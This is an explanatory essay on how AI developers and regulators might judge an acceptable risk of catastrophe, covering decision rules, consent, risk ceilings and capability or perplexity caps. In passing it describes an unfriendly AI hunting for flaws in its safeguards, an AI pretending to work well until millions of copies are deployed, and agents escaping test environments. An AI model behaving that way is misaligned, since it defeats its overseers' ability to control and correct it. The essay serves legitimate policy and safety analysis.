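People face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, when they can imagine the outcomes of a choice but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* includes AI among the problems that may involve this kind of uncertainty. The developer of the 1% design may face a milder version, sure only that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%. The earlier average of about 2.1% over that range assumed that each order of magnitude was equally likely, and the developer may have no grounds for that assumption.

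Many people dislike bets with unknown odds, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance.

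A common rule for ambiguity-averse people is to judge each option by its worst credible probability. If success is worth 100 points and the risk could be as high as 10%, launching is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, exactly as much as the baseline. If success is worth 91, launching is worth only 81.9. Under this rule, the value that success must exceed depends entirely on the top of the range:

| Highest credible risk | Value that success must exceed (baseline = 90) |
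|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 |
| 2% | 91.8 |
| 5% | 94.7 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 112.5 |
| 50% | 180 |

The bottom of the range doesn't affect the decision, so a developer who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 10% gets the same answer as one who thinks it is between 9% and 10%, although the first has much better reasons to be hopeful.

A more serious problem is deciding where the range ends. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% counts as credible, success would have to be worth more than 900,000 points. If the developer leaves out everyone who puts the risk above 2%, a value of 92 is enough. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of a program that calculates the sine of any number from 0 to 2π with a worst-case error below 10⁻⁸. That guarantee is correct for the range he chose to consider, but if a user enters a larger number, the error can be as large as you like.

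Ambiguity-averse people can easily forget that the rule must also apply to holding back. Suppose that only survival counts and that a friendly AI would end all background risk. If the background risk could be anything from 1% to 15%, the worst credible chance of catastrophe is 15% for holding back and 10% for launching, so the cautious rule favours launching. If the background risk could be at most 5%, it favours holding back.

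Other rules ignore probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the baseline is a safe 90, maximin rejects the launch however small the risk and however great the benefit. *Maximin*, an article on regulation, argues that the rule is more likely to reduce well-being than to increase it. The article finds the rule attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then lead to the same choice.

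The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that his rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome gets a weight of w, launching scores (1 − w) × 100 + w × 0, which beats a safe baseline of 90 when w is below 10%, the same as the break-even probability. With only two outcomes, choosing how pessimistic to be is therefore the same calculation as choosing a probability of failure, and 5% is no easier to justify as a degree of pessimism than as a forecast.

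### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) separates ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. Under her theory of risk avoidance, risk-weighted expected utility, one values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to get at least that. One then adds the gain from each successively better outcome, multiplied by an adjusted chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might simply square the chance, so that 50% counts as 25% and 99% as about 98%.

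Suppose the 1% design has a 1% chance of catastrophe (0 points), a 49% chance of making no difference (90) and a 50% chance of success (100). Its expected value is 0.49 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 94.1. The risk-weighted calculation starts at 0. The 99% chance of getting at least 90 points adds 0.99² × 90 = 88.2, and the 50% chance of getting 10 more adds 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. The total is 90.7, so launching is still better than a certain 90, but its advantage shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.7.

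If the only outcomes are success and a catastrophe worth 0, the developer should launch when (1 − p)² × G is greater than B, or in other words when

p < 1 − √(B/G).

| What success would bring | Limit by expected value | Limit with squared chances |
|---|---|---|
| 91 points instead of 90 | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| 100 points instead of 90 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 83% |

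When the risk is small, squaring the probability of success roughly halves the largest acceptable risk. The 1% design therefore fails if success is worth 91 and passes easily if it is worth 100. In Buchak's theory, every year of life can keep its full value, but a year that is only probable gets a weight lower than its probability. Diminishing utility would instead make the fiftieth year worth less than the tenth.

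The 40 years of life without the AI are an average, so a risk-averse person should reduce that figure too. This doesn't change the limits in the table because, if people die at a constant rate, squaring the chance of surviving to each date halves life expectancy with or without the AI, and the two reductions cancel.

Risk aversion also makes no difference if only survival counts. Launching and holding back each then end in either survival or extinction, so even a very risk-averse developer would prefer whichever has the higher chance of survival. People who oppose a launch out of caution about extinction therefore still need to show that launching would make extinction more likely than holding back would.

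The main difficulty is that squaring the chances is only an example. Someone more cautious could cube them, which lowers the limit in the 60-year case from 18% to about 13%. An individual can reasonably choose any of these attitudes to risk for a private gamble, but a launch would apply one attitude to about 8 billion people who disagree about risk.

### Never betting everything

Scott Alexander argues in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* that people should not stake everything they have, even on a very good bet. He imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet on one coin flip a day, double or nothing, guessing right 75% of the time. Every dollar bet returns $1.50 on average. A gambler who bets everything each time will have about $7,600 on average after five flips, but has a 76% chance of having lost everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling and finance, the gambler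 would bet half of the money each time.

Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society recovered from losses such as leaded gasoline and thalidomide. But he thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, a few would die in accidents and everyone else would be much better off. If they tried ten like AI with the same odds, there would be a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that everyone would die.

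The usual reply is that the Kelly criterion is itself a way of maximising expected utility. It suits a person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. If the gambler bets a fraction f, the expected change in utility from one flip is

0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.5. A gambler who valued every extra dollar equally should bet everything. Alexander's example is therefore a good argument against counting dollars, or points that work like dollars, but it leaves expected utility intact.

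The Kelly criterion can also be defended without appealing to anyone's utility. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always bets a different fraction. But this applies to bets that people can repeat and make as small as they like. A developer can do something similar by releasing a design gradually, if a small release risks less than a large one.

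Taken literally, logarithmic utility is far too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize could justify any chance of losing everything. Alexander supposes that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001% chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he doesn't think people should have refused it. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world where nobody ever tries to build AI and something else kills everyone a century or two later. If some risk of ruin is acceptable, the developer has to decide how much, which requires something like a break-even probability.

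Alexander's example depends heavily on its odds. If each of the ten designs carried a 1% risk instead of 50%, the chance of survival would be about 90% rather than one in 1,024. The casino comparison is also misleading in one respect, because a gambler who walks away keeps the $1,000, while a developer who holds back leaves humanity exposed to the background risk.

### When a probability is too small to count

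If you weight every outcome by its probability, however small, a large enough outcome can override everything else. Yudkowsky invented an example that became known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. Even if you give the threat only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being true, the stranger just has to name far more than 10³⁰ victims for paying to have the higher expected value.

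Counting people who could live in the future leads to the same problem. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth. At that figure, an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has an expected loss of 10 billion lives, instead of the 8,000 Häggström calculated for people now alive. Bostrom's larger figures allow for settling other galaxies, and under some of them even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström points out that nobody could live by such calculations, because crossing a street has a greater chance than 10⁻³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

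One solution is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, a view the philosopher Bradley Monton defended in 2019. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon had suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men did not worry about it. Even under this high cut-off, a 0.1% or 1% risk could not be ignored, since these are ten and a hundred times larger.

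The journalist Dylan Matthews compared the case for AI safety work to Pascal's mugging after attending a conference of effective altruists. He complained that its supporters would have to know whether the chance of success was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* objects that uncertainty about AI is no reason to think the chance is that small. It also quotes a comparison with volunteers in a US presidential campaign, who each have perhaps a one in 100,000 to one in 10 million chance of changing the result, yet nobody tells them to stay home on the grounds that the probability is too low to count.

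Anyone who ignores risks below a cut-off has to apply the cut-off to the total risk. Otherwise, a developer could divide a 1% risk into 200 different ways for the design to fail, each with a chance of one in 20,000, and ignore them all. The developer could also launch 1,000 designs that each carried a one in 20,000 risk, for a total risk of almost 5%.

Cut-offs also have a more basic problem. Suppose you are certain to receive a prize, and someone offers to make it a thousand times better if you accept a 0.1% lower chance of winning. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after 20,000 such trades, your chance of winning anything is about one in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it reckless to keep trading and timid to stop at some point, and they find both implausible for many kinds of goods.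 The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, which they are not inclined to do.

Uncertainty about moral theories can create the same difficulty. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines the proposal that people who are unsure which theory is right should average over theories as they do over outcomes. Suppose a developer has a 99% credence that only the 8 billion people now alive matter, and a 1% credence that 10¹⁶ future people matter equally. The expected loss from extinction is then about 10¹⁴ lives, over 12,000 times the number of people now alive, so a theory the developer thinks is probably false determines the decision.

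These puzzles are a reason to be careful with extreme values, but they don't make a 1% risk negligible. In an earlier example, a world of permanent suffering had a score of −10,000 and a probability of one in 10,000, which was enough to reverse the decision about the 1% design. That probability is exactly Buffon's cut-off, so a developer who relied on the result would have to defend counting that outcome in full. The developer would not have to defend counting ordinary extinction, which had a score of 0 and a probability of 1%.

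### Gains for some and losses for others

An expected-value calculation adds up the gains and losses of different people. Suppose the 1% design, if friendly, would add six months to every life. On average, launching would add almost five months for a person with 10 years left, but take away more than five weeks from a person with 60 years left, who has more to lose. If there are equal numbers of each, the total favours launching, although half the people would be better off without it.

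Many critics of simple addition would give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom argues that this would probably favour launching sooner, partly because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. The conflict disappears if the benefits are large enough. If success added 20 years to every life, the 1% design would give each person in the example more than 19 extra years on average.

Even if everyone stood to gain from a launch, the developer would still have to ask them first. In Häggström's example of the taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, the driver at least asks the passengers, whose lives are at stake. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people before releasing a new model. The passengers also know that their risk is 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI.

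In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström accepts that this can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single refusal would stop it, and such a rule would have prevented most of the technical progress that made people rich. He instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

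No institution can currently hold a worldwide vote on a launch. An American developer supported by every American would have the consent of about 4% of humanity. A majority vote would also expose many people to the risk against their will. If 60% of 8 billion people agreed to a launch, 3.2 billion would not have. Children and future generations could not vote.

Some people doubt that imposing a risk is wrong in itself. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people endanger others whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while carrying the flu. If this is acceptable, the argument must be about the size of the risk. That is true, but drivers accept similar risks from each other, voters can change the traffic laws, and a ten-mile drive in the United States has only about a one in eight million chance of killing anyone. None of these justifications applies to a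 private company that exposes everyone to a 1% risk of extinction.

A stronger reply is that the people who die while others wait did not consent either. About 62 million people die every year. If the design could have saved some of them, a majority vote to wait imposes a decision on them that they may have strongly opposed. Requiring consent for a launch but not for a delay therefore favors the status quo.

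That advantage is easier to defend than it may seem. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and that a dying patient is entitled to choose a dangerous operation for themselves but not for everyone else in the hospital. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery is weakest here. One commenter objected that he had replaced the patient with a planner who ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the options can help whoever makes the decision, and that the processes that settle the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate anyway. The first part of his reply is fair, but flaws in those processes are a reason to improve them and don't justify a developer going ahead without asking.

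If consent matters, a developer whose design passes the break-even test still needs permission to launch it from people who have seen the estimate and know how uncertain it is. A launch can still be a bad gamble even with their permission, since a majority could vote for one that was likely to kill them.

### Designing for the worst case

In 2010, the LessWrong commenter who compared launching with the Holocaust first argued that good engineers assume the worst will happen and design for it. In the commenter's view, an AI without a proof of safety therefore should not be launched, because it might destroy humanity.

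Engineers do work this way, but mostly to decide how to build something. An engineer who assumes that a cable will snap adds a second cable and then builds the bridge. Similarly, a developer could assume that the 1% design is unfriendly and add safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe. If those safeguards would stop nine unfriendly designs out of ten, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1%. The developer still has to decide whether 0.1% is low enough, and can't use the engineering rule to do so.

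*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One good reason is that something may be actively looking for a weakness. A lock that one key in a million can open is safe against accidents, but not against a thief who can try a million keys. An unfriendly AI might search for the one flaw in its safeguards, so even a rare flaw could be likely to cause a failure. This is a reason to estimate a higher probability of catastrophe, which fits easily into an expected-value calculation. Terrible consequences are also a reason for caution, but the calculation already counts them separately, so raising the probability because of them would exaggerate the danger.

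The precautionary principle has a similar ambiguity. The weak form allows people to act against a serious danger before they have proof, which someone who decides by expected value already accepts. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to create the danger. Häggström takes this position when he writes that AI developers must show, before release, that the risk is small. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* describes a public statement with a similar demand. Its signatories do not want to stop ordinary AI, but they think nobody should build a possible superintelligence without first making a strong case that doing so is wise.

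Häggström gives an example of what happens without such a burden. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concludes that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but OpenAI released it even though the report adds that "further research is needed".

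The main objection to the strong form is that holding back is also dangerous. Alexander's essay quotes Aaronson on the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were preventing disasters. By making nuclear power more expensive, they increased fossil fuel use and so contributed to climate change. A rule against any action that might cause a catastrophe would have forbidden both building the plants and blocking them.

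Alexander agrees about nuclear power but not about AI. A faulty reactor does limited damage and people soon notice, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until millions of copies were in use. He also thinks that technology's good record in general doesn't justify a particular project with obvious dangers, just as exaggerated past fears about science would be no reason to let Osama bin Laden run a virus laboratory.

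A more careful form of precaution would apply only to irreversible catastrophes and would count those risked by waiting as well as those risked by launching. For the 1% design, it would lead to the same decision as the earlier survival rule, under which waiting is better only while further work reduces the design's risk faster than the background risk accumulates.

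## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A developer can fix a risk ceiling in advance, the highest chance of catastrophe it will impose whatever the benefits, instead of doing a new expected-value calculation at every launch. The best-known example comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to go ahead only if the chance of this was below three in a million. The calculated risk was allegedly below his limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk exactly at the limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

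### What the physicists calculated

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion in heated air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature. Their safety factor was the ratio of losses to gains, not a probability.

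Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had worked with a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he said, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did make the statement, because Compton could easily have corrected Buck and apparently never tried. But Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The most likely explanation may be that Compton gave Buck a number with no calculation behind it.

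*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) retells the story, which it calls apocryphal, but gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. It proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control.

To compare the physicists' result with a limit of three in a million, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the analysis was wrong. The physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction would spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. If there was a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a one in 100 chance of ignition given such an error, the total risk was one in 100,000, more than three times the limit. Those figures are invented, but nobody had better ones, so the physicists could not have shown that the bomb met the limit.

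### What a fixed limit gains and loses

Compton's reported limit was useful because he chose it before he knew the answer. A developer who has spent years on a design can usually find a value for success that makes the launch look worthwhile, but a limit announced in advance is harder to explain away. A limit also lets people agree on a rule when they disagree about values. The break-even probabilities in the earlier sections ranged from 0.001% to 97%, but two companies can both promise to keep the risk below 0.1% without settling the disputes behind that range.

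A ceiling on risk ignores the baseline and the benefits of a launch. Suppose the ceiling is 0.5% per launch and the background risk is 3%. A design has a 1% risk of being unfriendly, but would remove all of the background risk if it were friendly. The ceiling forbids the launch and leaves humanity with three times the risk. The ceiling would also permit a design with a 0.4% risk whose success was worth only 90.1 points against a baseline of 90, even though the break-even probability for that design is about 0.1%. A developer can avoid the second mistake by requiring every design to pass both the ceiling and the break-even test. Avoiding the first mistake requires an exception for emergencies, which developers would be tempted to abuse.

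A limit on acceptable risk also needs to specify whether it applies to each launch or to all launches combined. A limit on each launch doesn't cap the total risk of many launches, so a developer who wants to cap the total needs a risk budget from which each launch's risk is subtracted.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft designers work under a much stricter limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a "catastrophic failure condition", a fault that would probably destroy the aircraft. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one in 10 million for all such faults together, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind, and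 divided the target equally among them.

Nobody can observe a rate of one in a billion directly during an aircraft's development. But airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so investigators would soon notice if the combined rate were well above one in 10 million. Engineers can also count how often single parts fail harmlessly and use those counts to calculate how often several would fail together.

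Nuclear power has a less reassuring record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark. The comparison is rough, because most of those reactors were outside American control and many were old, but it shows that a risk can turn out to be higher than the designers intended. Regulators tightened their rules after each accident.

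An AI developer can learn in the same way from small failures, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. But the developer has no tested model for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the number of escapes, and would have no opportunity to correct the estimate after a catastrophe.

### One percent per company per month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a limit on existential risk from frontier AI companies. Under its plan, the US government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each company. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and could require the result to stay below 1% a month.

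The 1% comes from the group's example of a dangerous 18-month period in which regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Spreading a 40% risk over 18 months and three companies gives each company just under 1% a month. The table shows how a risk of exactly 1% a month would add up.

| Companies at the limit | 1 month | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
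| 1 | 1% | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 3% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% | 60% | 78% |

The calculation works only if regulation doesn't lengthen the 18 months, but the plan is meant to slow development. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If regulation delayed development by that full year, the dangerous period would last 30 months, and three companies at the limit would together create a 60% risk. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.57%. A limit per company also allows more total risk whenever another company enters the market.

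The AI Futures Project chose its limit of 1% a month by asking what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead. Unlike Compton's reported limit, the 1% is not a judgment about what risk is tolerable. The group calls it "enormously high" in one sense and contrasts it with the aviation limit. Expressed per hour, 1% a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome at risk is far worse. The group would tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

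The group also doubts that the plan would work as intended. It would need competent assessors, and the existing outside risk report the group cites, by the evaluation group METR, gives no quantitative estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. An irreversible takeover is also hard to define. It might count as irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or only after a billion people have died, by which time no government could intervene. The group still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its four options because, unlike a simple limit on speed, it would reward companies for making AI safer, for example by using a less efficient but more transparent design.

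The group also worries that assessors might look only a short way ahead. In the earlier example, the design has a 1% chance of being unfriendly, and an unfriendly version has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe each month, so the design adds only 0.1% of risk in its first month. A company could launch ten unrelated designs like it at once and stay within a 1% monthly limit, even though their total risk would eventually approach 10%. If the company could not safely withdraw a design after launch, the assessors can prevent this by counting the design's full 1% risk in its launch month.

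### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A government that fears a rival will want to limit delay as well as danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that the government can guarantee both limits only if safety research is productive enough.

Gan's scenario again starts from the AI Futures Project's invented figure of 75%. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.92% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline allows each advance in capability to arrive at most 12 months late, so development that would take 18 months at full speed can take at most 30.

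Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would alone create about 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), 30 months would not be enough. No schedule would then allow both promises to be kept, because pausing or reordering the work doesn't make researchers learn faster.

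Productivity of 57% is necessary but may not be sufficient, since the calculation leaves no computing power for building the model. Gan therefore describes a plan that does build it:

1. For 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research and leave capability where it is.
2. They then develop the model on the original 18-month schedule. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

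This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. In exchange, customers have no AI services until the model is finished, and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1%.

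The plan depends on early safety research still applying to later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew more capable, the plan would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rule, and represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline.

Gan's plan has a total risk of 8% because the hazard stays far below the monthly ceiling for most of the time and reaches it only at the end. An industry that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 4.92% a month for 30 months would also obey the rule, but it would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. Another of Gan's plans, a 12-month pause at the start with less safety research afterward, breaks the ceiling but has a total risk of 15%. A government that cares about the total should therefore limit the total, and use a monthly ceiling to catch dangerous periods early.

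### What current rules require

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, while a capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They thought risk thresholds were better founded but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also thought regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

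Lawmakers have so far not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". It does require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could create such a risk.

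The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must define measurable tiers of risk in advance and decide whether a model's risks, including loss of control, are acceptable before they release it. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates of risk, but the code does not set an acceptable probability.

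Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under such a framework, the developer of the 1% design would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, but nobody would have to say whether that meant a remaining risk of 1% or 0.001%.

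In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI development doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. He proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on speed. His objection holds against anyone who treats a 1% risk as fixed, but not against a ceiling, which forbids the launch until the developer has lowered the risk.

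### Limiting capability instead

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the plan would have companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't say where to put the threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

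OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text equals that of a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Companies measure loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

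Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which used Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

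| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures.

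A loss limit could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, partly because companies would put more effort into the other stages of training under a cap.

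Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a cap despite finding more problems with it. A company could game the measure, most crudely by building a model that never outputs the letter "Z". The model would assign zero probability to any text containing the letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms they were not allowed to use, so capability could jump if the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the obvious tricks, and think a flawed standard that companies can amend is better than none.

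Two equally capable designs would score the same on even a perfect measure of capability, though one had a 0.1% chance of being unfriendly and the other 5%. The condition that companies must show adequate safeguards is meant to distinguish them, but applying it still requires deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Limits on how companies use their models avoid some of the measurement problems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the delay over time. An auditor can check whether a company waited far more easily than whether its risk estimate is right. The AI Futures Project suggested a similar rule with a delay of nine months.
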